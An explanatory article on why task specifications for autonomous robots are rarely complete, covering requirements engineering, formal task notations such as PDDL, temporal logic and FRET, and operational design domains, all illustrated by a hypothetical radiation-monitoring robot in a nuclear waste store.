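# Completeness of Task Specifications in Verifying Autonomous Robots

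## What it means for a robot's task specification to be complete

A task specification for an autonomous robot describes in writing what the robot must do, what it must avoid, and the conditions in which it will work. Engineers verify the robot by checking it against this specification before they put it to work. A specification is complete if it leaves out nothing that matters. Verification does little to reveal omissions, because a robot can satisfy every line of its specification and still cause harm in a way the specification doesn't cover.

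Complete specifications are harder to write for autonomous robots than for ordinary machinery. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), written for a working group of the engineering society IEEE, describes an autonomous system as one that receives a goal and works out for itself how to reach it, in surroundings too varied for anyone to program each response in advance. The paper does not count an assembly-plant robot as autonomous, even a sophisticated one, because the plant controls its surroundings so strictly that engineers can predict everything it will do. It also treats complete requirements as a prerequisite of verification, which is hard to meet for a machine whose purpose is to cope with situations that nobody listed.

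### A robot in a waste store

In a hypothetical example, a wheeled robot measures radiation in a store for radioactive waste, where drums stand on racks in two rooms, A and B. In each room, it drives to a marked spot, takes a reading with its dose meter and sends the number to a control room. When its battery runs low, it returns to a charging dock in the corridor.

A requirement is a statement of what must be true in the world when the robot does its job. Here it might be that the control room learns within a day if radiation anywhere in either room exceeds a set limit. The specification is the written statement, often in formal logic, that engineers check the robot against. In this example, it requires the robot to visit both marked spots and send a reading from each at least once every 24 hours, and to head for the dock whenever its charge falls below 30%. A task model describes the job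 as a structure of steps, conditions and outcomes, such as "go to A, take a reading, go to B", with branches for failed steps. An environment assumption is a condition on the surroundings that a proof relies on, such as the door between the rooms staying open.

Robots are given jobs like this because a machine in the store spares a person the radiation, and because people find a patrol repeated many times a day dull and do it less carefully as the weeks pass. The danger and the repetition also make an omission from the specification more serious. In a dangerous place, there may be nobody nearby to notice that the robot has gone wrong, and if it gets stuck, someone may have to go in and fetch it, which defeats the purpose of sending a robot. With enough repetition, rare conditions come up regularly. Suppose a condition missing from the specification occurs once in 10,000 rounds. One robot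 making 20 rounds a day will meet it about once in 500 days. Fifty robots in a chain of warehouses, all running the same software with the same gap, will between them meet it about every ten days.

### Verification and validation

In its handbook for systems engineers, NASA distinguishes verification from validation. Verification establishes whether engineers built the product correctly. To verify a product, they gather evidence that it complies with every sentence in the requirements document that contains the word "shall". Validation establishes whether it was the right product to build, a question NASA wants engineers to keep asking. To validate a product, they test it in its intended environment, with typical users where possible, and compare what it does with what customers and users expected.

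Verification might show that the waste-store robot always heads for the dock when its charge falls below 30%. Validation would check whether 30% is enough to get it back to the dock from the far end of room B with a worn battery.

Requirements can also be verified and validated before any product exists. Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011) set out the resulting four questions in a grid. Verifying the requirements means asking whether they meet basic standards of quality, including completeness, while validating them means asking whether they properly represent what the customer needs. Completeness involves both, because part of it depends on careful drafting, which a reviewer can check at a desk, and part depends on facts about the store and the people who run it.

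According to NASA's handbook, systems sometimes pass verification and then fail validation, which usually causes delay and rework and occasionally leads to cancellation. The handbook recommends writing down early how operators will use the system and consulting that description often. This helps, but trials of an autonomous robot can include only some of the situations it will meet. Leahy and colleagues rule out exhaustive testing as the main way to verify such systems for this reason. Engineers therefore often prove that a mathematical model of the robot satisfies the specification.

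A proof of this kind covers every case in the model, which no set of trials can do. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) discusses such a proof for an unmanned aircraft, which a team led by Webster checked against the Rules of the Air. The result holds only if the logical formulas have the same meaning as the original rules and the model faithfully represents the aircraft. The team also translated only three short passages of the rules into logic, out of some 15,000 words of ordinary prose.

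### How requirement, specification and environment fit together

"Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997), by the software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, gives the standard account of these relationships. In Zave's summary of the paper, requirements are entirely about the environment. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary based on the paper, sorts statements about the environment by grammatical mood. A requirement is a wish that describes the environment as the customer would like the machine to make it. Domain knowledge states facts that are true with or without the machine. A specification is also a wish, but one that programmers can implement directly.

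Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes the relation between them as a single line:

E, S ⊢ R

E stands for the facts about the environment, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means that what is on its right follows from what is on its left, with no further knowledge of the world. If a machine that behaves according to S operates in an environment that fits E, R will be met.

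Jackson's example is a lift. The customer wants the car to stop at the right floor, but the controller can only switch a motor and read a sensor at each floor. Facts about the equipment connect what the controller does to where the car stops. The sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car travels a further 8 inches after the motor stops. A controller that switches the motor off as soon as the sensor comes on will therefore stop the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. If wear lets the car travel 12 inches instead of 8, the same controller still meets its specification, but passengers face a step of almost four inches.

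Requirements and specifications differ because the controller's reach is limited. In *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, Jackson and Zave (1995) give three rules that a requirement must satisfy before it can serve as a specification. It may mention only events that the machine takes part in, it may constrain only events that the machine controls, and it may not depend on the future. In their example of a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo, the requirement "Nobody enters without paying" fails the rules because the turnstile's computer receives a signal when a visitor pushes the barrier but not when the visitor enters. The designers have to satisfy the requirement indirectly, using facts such as that no one can enter without first pushing the barrier.

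The waste-store robot is in the same position. Its requirement concerns the radiation anywhere in a room, but it has only a reading from a meter at one spot. So E has to include a statement such as "whenever the radiation anywhere in the room exceeds the limit, the meter at the marked spot reads above the alarm level". If E also states that the door is open and the radio works, R follows from the patrol.

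A gap can lie in any of the three parts. If S omits the words "at least every 24 hours", a robot that patrols once a month satisfies it. R no longer follows, and an engineer who attempts the proof will discover the gap. A gap in E can be harder to see. If staff sometimes park a concrete shield between the racks and the marked spot, and nobody listed this as an exception, the proof is still valid, but the meter reads low while a drum leaks behind the shield. R might also omit a requirement, such as that the robot's wheels carry no contamination from room B into the corridor. Then the proof succeeds and every fact in E is true, but the robot contaminates the corridor a little more on each round. *On the Interplay Between Consistency, Completeness, and Correctness in Requirements Evolution* (Zowghi and Gervasi, 2003) states this limit explicitly. A proof of the relation shows that nothing R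 demands is missing from the specification and the description of the world, but not whether R itself is complete or correct.

Errors in E can look reasonable. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde calls this kind of deduction a satisfaction argument and illustrates it with an automatic handbrake that should release when the driver wants to move off. No sensor can detect that intention directly, so the designers reason that a driver who wants to start presses the accelerator, which raises the engine speed, and they have the controller release the brake when engine speed rises. But air conditioning also raises the engine speed, so on a hot day the brake can release when the driver doesn't intend to leave. Van Lamsweerde suggests that a serious incident at Warsaw airport may have had a similar origin. The braking logic of an Airbus A320 relied on the assumption that the wheels turn if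 and only if the plane is moving along the runway, which is false when a plane skids on a film of water.

He also distinguishes laws of nature from hypotheses about how things usually are and from expectations about what people will do. The distinction is useful in the store because radiation weakens with distance from a drum whatever anyone does, but the door between A and B stays open only until somebody shuts it.

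### Three senses of completeness

A specification is internally complete when it defines a response to every situation it can express. Reviewers can test this kind of completeness from the document alone. *Completeness, Robustness, and Safety in Real-Time Software Requirements Specification* (Jaffe and Leveson, 1989) gives a logical test for it, which is that the conditions that trigger the rules, joined by "or", must always be true. If there is a rule for an input above 5, there must be another for an input of 5 or below, and another for when no input arrives. Suppose the waste-store robot keeps patrolling while its charge is above 30% and heads for the dock when it is below. It has no instruction for a charge of exactly 30% or for a battery gauge that has stopped reporting.

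The test finds real mistakes, but it is easy to pass. Jaffe and Leveson note that as few as two rules can be enough. How many mistakes the test finds depends on how much of the robot's surroundings the rules already cover, so a specification that never mentions doors can pass without a rule for closed doors.

Completeness can also be relative to an external list of goals or hazards. Zowghi and Gervasi suggest that for safety-critical systems, "sufficient" completeness could mean covering the design's safety constraints and the requirements identified by a hazard analysis, a structured search for ways a system could cause harm. The list for the waste store might have three entries: the robot hits a rack, its battery dies mid-patrol, and a high reading fails to reach the control room. A specification that deals with all three is complete relative to this list, even if it ignores contaminated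 wheels, which are not on it.

Zowghi and Gervasi show how to keep this kind of completeness while a specification changes. At each revision, engineers prove that the new requirements and the new description of the world are consistent and that together they imply the previous versions. By induction, the final specification satisfies the need that started the project. In their example, an automatic gate, that need is "Only authorized persons can enter the building". They accept this statement without proof from the customer, a company's security officer. If it should also have mentioned fire crews, every later proof can still succeed despite the omission.

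External completeness, the most demanding sense, requires the specification to include everything in the world that matters to the task or to safety. Jaffe and Leveson report a failure to meet this requirement in air traffic control software that American designers wrote for American centres and Britain later reused. The designers had not allowed for zero longitude, and the computer folded its map of Britain in two at the Greenwich meridian. Little in the original setting would have prompted them to consider zero longitude, since the American mainland lies entirely west of that line. A similar omission in the waste store might be a technician kneeling behind a rack, in a room that the specification treats as empty of people.

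Nobody can show that a specification is fully externally complete. Jackson argues that general statements about the physical world may have an unlimited number of exceptions. Zowghi and Gervasi write that "the only truly complete specification of something would be the thing itself". Engineers can compare a specification with outside sources such as experts and documents about earlier systems, but *Improving Requirements Completeness* (2023) points out that those sources may also have gaps, or that the team may not know of all the relevant ones. *A Never-Ending Story* (2025), a review of common misunderstandings about requirements, calls it a fallacy to declare requirements complete for software that keeps evolving, but still asks that they be sufficient.

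Sufficiency is a sensible aim, and Jaffe and Leveson accept that for many applications a complete specification would cost more than the gaps do. But they say engineers need to know the limits of a specification before deciding what to leave out. The waste-store team can meet that condition for the colour of the drums, which it considered and left out, but not for the technician behind the rack if it never considered that possibility.

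## How formal task models are built

Every task notation has parts that the writer must fill in and parts that can be left empty. None of the notations described here requires the writer to mention a technician kneeling behind a rack, but some make the writer more likely to think of one. Engineers often use several notations for the same robot, starting with a loose outline of the task and ending with formulas that a computer can check.

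### Goals, subtasks and plans

Hierarchical task analysis comes from human factors research, which studies how people work with machines. The analyst starts with a single goal, divides it into sub-goals, and keeps dividing wherever more detail would help. A plan at each level gives the order of the steps and when to stop. *Using role-play and Hierarchical Task Analysis for designing human-robot interaction* (Wingren, Andersson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with hammering a nail into a plank. The sub-goals are to steady the nail and to hammer it. Hammering divides into raising the hammer and striking, and the plan is to stop when the nail is flush.

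An analysis for the waste-store robot might look like this:

- Goal 0: measure the radiation in the store.
- Sub-goal 1: check room A (1.1 drive to the marked spot, 1.2 take a reading, 1.3 send it).
- Sub-goal 2: check room B in the same way.
- Sub-goal 3: return to the dock and charge.
- Plan 0: do 1, 2 and 3 in order, but if the charge falls below 30%, do 3 at once and then resume the unfinished step.

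The analyst has to write down both of the alternative sequences the plan allows. But the method doesn't require the analyst to list the conditions a step depends on, such as the door being open. It also leaves the level of detail to the analyst. Wingren and colleagues ask why the nail needs two sub-goals and not three, and how flush it must be. In the store, someone has to decide how close to the marked spot is acceptable.

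Wingren and colleagues used the method to design a robot that advises pharmacy customers. They filmed two pharmacists role-playing the sale of emergency contraception to three customers each, and a pharmacist on the research team refined the resulting analysis. Each goal and sub-goal became a state in the robot's program. The analysis could cover only situations that came up in the six staged sales or that the pharmacist remembered to add. The team also found that plans become cluttered when steps run in parallel or depend on what someone else has just done. The 30% rule is a small example, because the robot has to monitor its battery throughout all its other steps.

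### Conditions before and after each task

A precondition states what must be true before a task starts, and a postcondition states what the task will have made true when it ends. Logicians write this as {P} T {Q}, which means that if P holds and T runs to completion, Q holds afterwards. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, recommends writing both conditions for every task in a mission and comparing the conditions of neighbouring tasks. If a task needs something that the previous task doesn't guarantee, the designers have put the mission together wrongly and can find this out before anyone writes the software.

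Suppose the postcondition of "drive to A" is that the robot is in room A, and the precondition of "take a reading" is that the robot is standing still at the marked spot. A robot can be in room A without being at the spot, so the postcondition doesn't guarantee the precondition. The designers must either strengthen the postcondition or add a step. This check covers only conditions written down for at least one of the tasks. If neither task mentions a concrete shield between the racks and the meter, the check can pass even when a shield is there.

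Luckcuck also wants each task's description to cover what could make the task fail and how the robot should recover, since actions in the physical world don't always work. If the door to B is shut, for example, the robot might need a fallback task in which it reports the problem and returns to the dock.

A postcondition need only describe the task's goal, so side effects must be specified separately. In Dafny, a language for writing programs along with proofs about them, programmers state preconditions after "requires" and postconditions after "ensures". *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) explains that a third keyword, "modifies", lists what the code may change. This is stricter than using preconditions and postconditions alone, but the list can cover only things that the program represents. If no variable represents contamination on the robot's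 wheels, the list does not cover contamination picked up by driving through room B.

### Planning languages

With a planning language, engineers describe what the robot can do and leave the order of the steps to a program called a planner. The standard planning language is PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language). Engineers specify an initial state, a goal, and each action's preconditions and effects. For example, driving from A to B might require an open door and have the effect that the robot is in B and no longer in A. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal.

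In the basic form of PDDL, any fact missing from the initial state counts as false, and an action changes only what its effects list. Some omissions are therefore easier to detect than others. If the writer forgets to state that the door is open, the planner treats it as shut and finds no route, so someone will notice. But if a pallet in the corridor is left out, the planner treats the corridor as clear and produces a plan that looks fine.

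*Plan or not* (2014) identifies this assumption of completeness as the main limitation of automated planners. It lists four kinds of incompleteness that planning researchers have learned to handle, each of which has a counterpart in the store:

- Partial satisfaction of the goal: the battery may last for only one of the two readings.
- An incomplete initial state: nobody knows whether the door is open this morning.
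- Incomplete action models: the model of driving omits the effect of a wet floor.
- Incomplete knowledge of a human teammate's preferences: staff would like the robot to keep out of the corridor at shift change.

The paper's experiment used a simulated robot searching an office building after a disaster. The experimenters blocked some of the doors between rooms and told only the robot's human partner which ones, a minute into each 20-minute run. Unless the partner stepped in, the robot could discover a blocked door only by trying and failing to push it open. The robot's model still included doors, and a planner can treat a door's condition as unknown, but it has no comparable way to allow for a kind of object that the model leaves out.

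### State machines and behaviour trees

A state machine consists of a set of states and the transitions between them, each triggered by an event or condition. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) models a wheeled robot, much like the one in the waste store, that visits four points in a nuclear storage facility, measures the radiation at each and transmits the readings. One state machine covers the route and can end in Success, in ForbiddenFailure if the robot enters a restricted zone, or in Abort if the battery runs low.

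A second state machine supervises the robot's speed in three modes. In Patrol, the robot moves at full speed. A reading above one threshold puts it into Caution, which slows it down, and a reading above a higher threshold puts it into Emergency Retrieval. The team used a model checker, a program that examines every state a model can reach, and confirmed that this 209-state machine never gets stuck and always responds to the same events in the same way.

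To draw the model, the team had to decide what each mode does. In "Emergency Retrieval", the robot stops where it is, ignores its operator and waits for someone to fetch it, although the name could also mean that the robot drives itself out, and one passage of the paper describes the mode as "immediate withdrawal". The model doesn't cover who will fetch the robot or what dose they will receive. It also sorts every reading into safe, warning or critical, with no level for a meter that has stopped reporting. Jaffe and Leveson wanted specifications to cover this kind of missing input.

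Behaviour trees arrange the same kind of information in a tree whose leaves are actions and checks. Each leaf reports success, failure or "still running". A sequence node runs its branches in order until one fails, and a fallback node tries its branches in order until one succeeds. In the store, a fallback node might try "drive through the door to B" and, if that fails, "report the door shut and return to the dock". *Behavior Trees and State Machines in Robotics Applications* (2022) compared the two notations in open-source robot projects and found that they share similar concepts and that the use of behaviour trees was growing rapidly.

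Every leaf of a behaviour tree can fail, so the tree's writer is prompted to consider failure at each step. But the programmer still decides what counts as success. "Take a reading" may succeed as soon as the meter returns a number, even if a shield is in the way.

### Temporal logic

The notations so far describe how the robot goes about its job. With temporal logic, engineers state what must hold over time and leave open how the robot achieves it. Linear temporal logic (LTL) treats a run of the robot as an endless sequence of moments, at each of which a statement such as "the robot is in A" is either true or false. It has four main operators:

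- X p ("next"): p is true at the next moment.
- F p ("finally"): p is true now or at some later moment.
- G p ("globally"): p is true now and at every later moment.
- p U q ("until"): q becomes true at some point, and p stays true until then.

Operators can be combined. For example, if a stands for "the robot is in A", G F a means that the robot will keep returning to A forever. A related language, computation tree logic (CTL), describes branching futures, so a writer can require a condition to hold on every possible path or on at least one.

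A formula is precise, but it may not be what the writer meant. Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019), in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, give an example with a kitchen and an office that carries over directly to rooms A and B. An engineer who wants the robot to visit A before B might write

F(a ∧ F b)

where ∧ means "and". A robot that goes to B, then A, then B again satisfies this, although it entered B first. To rule that out, the engineer has to add (¬b) U a, which means that the robot stays out of B until it has been in A.

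Abeywickrama and colleagues make a similar slip. They describe one property as a guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers Caution mode. Leaving out its probability operator, the formula is F(warning ∧ caution), which requires only that the two coincide at least once. A robot that slowed down for the first warning and ignored later ones would pass. The English description is closer to G(warning → F caution), where → means "if … then". Another check in the same study ties each radiation reading to a speed command, so the weak formula is not the only safeguard.

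Writers of temporal logic must choose between "always" and "eventually", which ordinary prose often blurs. But plain linear temporal logic (LTL) does not measure elapsed time. If p means that a reading arrives, the formula F p ("eventually p") is true even if the reading arrives ten years later, so a requirement for a reading every 24 hours needs an extended logic with time limits.

### A catalogue of mission patterns

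Menghi and colleagues compiled a catalogue of 22 patterns so that engineers would not have to write such formulas from scratch. Each pattern has a name, a description and template formulas. The researchers collected 245 mission requirements, written in ordinary English, from 306 papers whose titles suggested robot movement. The papers were published between 2013 and 2017 in four leading robotics conferences and journals. Two of the researchers labelled the requirements with keywords, merged keywords that described the same problem, such as "visit" and "reach", and dropped those that concerned only an action, such as "balance". The catalogue has ten patterns for movement, six for avoidance and six for reactions to events.

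One of the 245 requirements describes a robot that patrols a site and checks valve levers and dial gauges at four points, to help decide whether machines need shutting down. The researchers labelled this requirement "patrol" and "instantaneous reaction". These labels leave out the purpose of the readings, which a safety engineer would consider first.

The team then tested the catalogue on 441 other mission requirements. Five were scenarios written with the companies Bosch and PAL Robotics, and the patterns could express all of them. The other 436 came from two robot programming environments, and two of the researchers analysed each one separately. They judged 370 expressible with the patterns, but 102 of these were ambiguous to at least one researcher. Both thought the other 268 were clear, but they chose different patterns for 156 of them and the same patterns for only 112.

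The researchers also compared the patterns with 1,251 existing temporal logic specifications and reported that 1,154 (92%) could be obtained from the patterns. Of the 1,216 formulas in the largest group, only 424 matched at first. Another 442 matched after the team added new variants of the reaction patterns to the catalogue, and 129 more after it rewrote formulas that referred to the past. The total also includes 127 statements about the robot's starting state, which match no pattern. Some of the 22 patterns therefore came from the test material rather than the original 245 requirements, and 92% is a generous estimate of how much new material the catalogue would cover.

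Both tests measure whether the patterns can express what people had already written, so they can't show whether those people left out anything that mattered. Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Mission Specification Patterns for Mobile Robots* that the original catalogue ignored quantities such as time, energy and the probability of failure. With the original patterns, the waste-store team could require endless patrols of A and B but not one every 24 hours. The paper's second catalogue adds 22 patterns for such quantities. They could fully express 20 of 21 requirements from recent papers, and the accompanying software translated 15 of those 20 into logic automatically.

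### Structured English in FRET

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) takes sentences in restricted English and turns them into temporal logic. In the current version, which Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025) describe in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, a sentence has up to seven fields. The battery rule could fill them like this:

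| Field | Waste-store example | If the writer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | in patrol mode | The rule applies to the whole run |
| Condition | whenever charge < 30 | The rule needs no trigger |
| Component | Robot | Compulsory |
| Shall | shall | Compulsory |
| Probability | with probability > 0.99 | The required probability is 1 |
| Timing | within 60 seconds | "Eventually" |
| Response | satisfy headingToDock | Compulsory |

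FRET builds the formula from these fields in a fixed order. If the model's clock ticks once a second, the timing and response become F≤60 dock, meaning that the robot heads for the dock within 60 ticks. The tool limits this to the period that the scope covers and then attaches the probability, which gives P>0.99[F≤60 dock]. Next it adds the condition. "Whenever" applies the rule at every moment when the charge is low, while "when" applies it only at the moment the charge drops, or at the start if it is already low. Finally, the tool repeats the rule for every stretch of the run in patrol mode. Leaving the scope aside, the result is

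G(low → P>0.99[F≤60 dock])

Mavridou and colleagues considered putting the probability at the front, so that it would cover the whole sentence, but rejected this because a rare condition could then hide a complete failure. If the charge falls below 30% on only one run in 200, a robot that never heads for the dock still satisfies "if the charge is low, head for the dock" on 99.5% of runs, whereas it fails when the probability is inside the rule.

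Leaving out an optional field can make a FRET sentence wrong without the writer noticing. If the timing is missing, it defaults to "eventually", so a robot that heads for the dock an hour after the warning still complies. *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) shows the benefit of filling in the fields. Its requirement gives a component 10 seconds to bring its current back down after the current and the wind speed have both stayed above their limits for a set period.

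An empty field can also reflect a gap in the original requirements. Farrell and colleagues wrote 42 FRET requirements for an aircraft engine controller and left the scope field empty in 38 of them. The original requirements named two operating modes but gave no rule for switching between them.

FRET has no direct way to write "every drum" or "some drum" either. The same researchers had to use stand-in variables in seven requirements for an inspection rover. If a waste-store team instead wrote one requirement per drum, any drum delivered later would have no requirement. Writers can group detailed requirements under a general one, but *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), which covers a robot that helps people dress, notes that the grouping has no logical meaning. FRET doesn't use it to check whether the detailed requirements together imply the general one.

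### What researchers use

*Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed research published between 2007 and 2024. It covered 181 papers, selected from 20,764 search results, that applied formal methods to autonomous robots. Of these, 130 used model checking, 117 modelled the system as states and transitions, and 90 stated the properties to check in temporal logic. The survey classed six as formal specification alone.

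The six papers in the last figure may not be the only ones that took specification seriously, because the categories describe techniques and overlap, and nobody can run a model checker without first writing a specification. A paper counted under model checking may be mostly about finding missing requirements, or may not address them at all. The survey has no count of papers that examined completeness, because its three research questions concern which methods researchers use, how machine learning has affected them and how the field has changed. According to the survey, the totals for model checking, theorem proving and runtime verification (checking a robot's behaviour as it runs) may also be inflated because the search terms named those approaches.

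The prominence of model checking is probably not just a product of the search. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019), an earlier survey with a different search method, also found it to be the most common approach. Azaiez and colleagues found a state-and-transition model of the system paired with properties in temporal logic in 65 of the 181 papers. These properties can refer only to things that the model represents. If the waste-store model has variables only for the robot's position, its battery and the radiation level, engineers can check thousands of combinations, but none will include the technician.

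## How operating domains are described

A proof about the waste-store robot relies on facts about its surroundings, such as an open door and a working radio. Engineers of self-driving vehicles record such facts in an operational design domain (ODD), a statement of the conditions they designed the vehicle for. Most standards for writing an ODD concern roads, but the waste-store robot needs one too. Its ODD might require a dry floor, open doors between the rooms and working lights.

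### From a definition to a taxonomy

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), a vocabulary of driving automation. An ODD is the set of operating conditions under which an automated system is "specifically designed to function". The definition lists restrictions of environment, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features, but the list is open-ended ("including, but not limited to"). One example is a vehicle that drives only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. Another is a truck that carries parts by a fixed route from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, in the daytime only.

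These illustrations aren't finished ODDs, but they show how much a short description leaves open. Neither mentions snow, so a reader can't tell whether the truck may drive in it. It can also be unclear when a vehicle has left its ODD. In a third example, a vehicle that needs visible lane lines keeps driving through a short stretch where they have faded, and asks a person to take over only when they disappear for longer. SAE International doesn't necessarily count the short stretch as leaving the ODD, because the vehicle's software determines when a change in conditions calls for a fallback.

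A writer who works through a taxonomy, a hierarchical list of attributes, is less likely to forget snow. The international standard ISO 34503, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), provides one with three main branches:

- Scenery: things that stay in place, such as zones, road surfaces, junctions and signs.
- Environmental conditions: weather, airborne particles, light and data connections.
- Dynamic elements: other road users and the vehicle itself.

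An ODD that includes a broad attribute also includes everything under it. For example, an ODD that includes rainfall includes heavy rain, so if a vehicle can handle only light rain (below 2.5 mm an hour), its makers must state that limit. Attributes can also depend on one another, as when a vehicle may drive at 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. Writers may add attributes and leave out any that are irrelevant to their vehicle. ISO accepts that in practice no ODD will cover everything a vehicle may meet.

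### Operational domain, design domain and monitor

The operational domain is the set of conditions that a vehicle may actually meet, whether or not it can handle them. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, defines both domains mathematically. Each attribute of the surroundings has a set of possible values, and the operational domain (OD) contains every combination of them:

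OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

D₁ is the set of values for the first attribute, D₂ the set for the second, and so on. An ODD specification is a list of statements about the attributes, and the ODD is the part of the operational domain in which all the statements are true:

ODD = {c ∈ OD : c satisfies the specification}

In Shakeri's example, a vehicle may drive only on motorways and only where there are no pedestrians. Road type has three values (motorway, regional and rural) and pedestrians are either present or absent. The operational domain therefore has six combinations, and the ODD contains one of them. A third statement limits the vehicle's speed to at most 60 km/h in the English version, but the formula requires a speed below 60, so the two differ at exactly 60. The battery rule in the waste store had a similar gap at exactly 30%.

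An ODD monitor is software that checks the specification against the current operational domain, which is the set of values the vehicle's sensors are measuring. If every statement in the specification is true, the vehicle is inside its ODD. When the vehicle is about to leave its ODD, ISO expects it to hand over to a person, switch to a reduced mode or carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which aims to stop the vehicle with as little danger as possible. A monitor in the waste store could check the floor, the doors and the lights, and send the robot back to its dock if any of them did not meet the specification.

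The monitor can check only the attributes someone has listed. ASAM, an industry body that writes standards for vehicle development and testing, uses "operational domain" to mean the world as it is, whereas Shakeri's formula contains only the chosen attributes. If smoke isn't one of them, the formula treats a smoky motorway and a clear one as the same element, and the monitor gives the same result for both.

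### Attributes that nobody listed

ODD writers can choose whether conditions that the ODD doesn't mention are allowed (a permissive ODD) or forbidden (a restrictive ODD). In ASAM's concept paper for OpenODD, a language for writing ODDs, a blank permissive ODD lets the vehicle drive in every condition in the taxonomy, while a blank restrictive ODD lets it drive in none.

Shakeri describes the permissive rule as a basic assumption. Under this rule, if a specification doesn't mention road types, the vehicle may use all of them. This is reasonable when designers omit an attribute because it makes no difference, such as smoke for a vehicle whose sensors work in it. But they might also omit smoke because the vehicle has no smoke detector, and the rule would allow the vehicle to operate in smoke in both cases.

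For the ODD as a whole, ASAM recommends considering the restrictive rule. It cites an argument from MUSICC, a project to catalogue driving scenarios, that engineers are unlikely to have designed a vehicle specifically for a condition they didn't foresee, so such a condition should fall outside the ODD.

The restrictive rule works well for an attribute that is in the taxonomy but not in the ODD. It does much less for one that is missing from both, as two conditions in the waste store illustrate:

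| Condition | Unlisted means allowed | Unlisted means forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| People: in the taxonomy but not in the ODD | The robot patrols around the technician | The monitor stops the robot if its sensors detect the technician |
| Smoke: in neither | The robot patrols in smoke | The ODD forbids this, but the monitor has no check for smoke and the robot patrols anyway |

Taken literally, the restrictive rule would also prevent the robot from ever working, because every real situation has features that nobody listed. The colour of the drums is one example, and repainting them would take the store outside the ODD. Someone still has to decide which unlisted features matter. The rule may be more useful after an accident, because it makes clear that the designers never offered the robot for use in smoke.

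An ODD can also mix the rules. Under ISO 34503, once a writer includes a zone, such as a port or a freight distribution centre, everything inside it belongs to the ODD unless the writer excludes it. A team that lists "the waste store" as a zone and excludes nothing has therefore included the technician, a wet floor and the concrete shield without naming them.

### What software can check

ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0 of OpenODD in April 2025. It lets writers express an ODD as a spreadsheet, in YAML (a plain-text format of names and values) or in ASAM's language for test scenarios, and translate it between these formats.

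Software can then compare one ODD with another. In an example from the concept paper, a vehicle can't handle cyclists, dense traffic, fog or snow, but a city's ODD excludes only lorries, so the vehicle isn't allowed to drive itself there. The comparison depends on a shared taxonomy. If the taxonomy had no entry for trams, the comparison wouldn't show that the city has them and the vehicle was never designed for them. ASAM holds that a taxonomy can never be exhaustive, but that each ODD should be complete relative to its taxonomy, with every attribute classed as inside or outside the ODD.

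*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) turns the ISO taxonomy into a template that writers fill in. Pkl, Apple's language for configuring products and software, rejects values outside a set range. In the paper's demonstration, the template caps the speed limit at 30, and the software does not produce an ODD with a limit of 31. The direction of travel has no default, so the writer must choose left or right.

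Lane width does have a default of 2.7 metres, so the field is filled in even if the writer never thinks about lanes, as happens with an empty timing field in FRET. Skoglund and colleagues call their ODD restrictive because writers must specify parameters explicitly, but the default lets them leave lane width unspecified. Writers filling in the template can change its properties but can't add new ones, so they have to revise the template before they can include a new condition. Skoglund and colleagues acknowledge that their template may contain errors or lack elements.

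*VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) translates ODDs from YAML into logic and passes them to a solver, a program that looks for values that make a set of formulas true. The solver can check whether a particular situation satisfies the ODD and whether any situation can. If none can, the ODD contradicts itself. The solver handled an ODD of 1,000 variables, and the running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations checked, up to 5,000.

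Their worked example is a parking assistant. It may operate in a parking area that is on a curve and longer than 12 metres, unless the area is both covered by a puddle or snow and located on the shoulder or partly in the vehicle's lane. The solver correctly rejects a 13-metre area on a snowy shoulder. But it would accept the same area if the shoulder were icy, because the exclusion covers only puddles and snow. It would also accept the area if the description left out the surface, because the solver could then choose any surface other than a puddle or snow.

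### How a missing attribute affects test coverage

Suppose the waste-store team lists ten attributes with four values each. The floor, for example, might be dry, damp, wet or flooded. The ten attributes give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. A simulator that tests one combination a second will finish in about 12 days, and the team can then report that it has tested the whole ODD.

Now suppose that dust in the air also matters, at four levels, but nobody listed it, so the simulated air is clean in every test. The real space has 4¹¹ = 4,194,304 combinations, and the team has tested a quarter of them. With two missing attributes of this kind, the share falls to a sixteenth, and with three, to a sixty-fourth, but the coverage report shows 100% in all three cases.

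These fractions weight all combinations equally. If dust has no effect on the robot, the untested three quarters don't matter. If the air is clean on 99 rounds out of 100, the tests represent most of the robot's work. Some ODD models attach probabilities to conditions for this reason. But the team can't estimate how often dust occurs, or test whether it affects the robot, until someone identifies it as a possible condition.

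### Lists drawn from experience

Borrowing other people's lists is one way to think of more conditions. *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* (Koopman and Fratrik, 2019) gives a list compiled from a variety of autonomous vehicle projects. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, had described an operational design domain (ODD) in terms of road types, geography, speed, weather and "other domain constraints". Koopman and Fratrik found that these other constraints were extensive and hard to list without experience.

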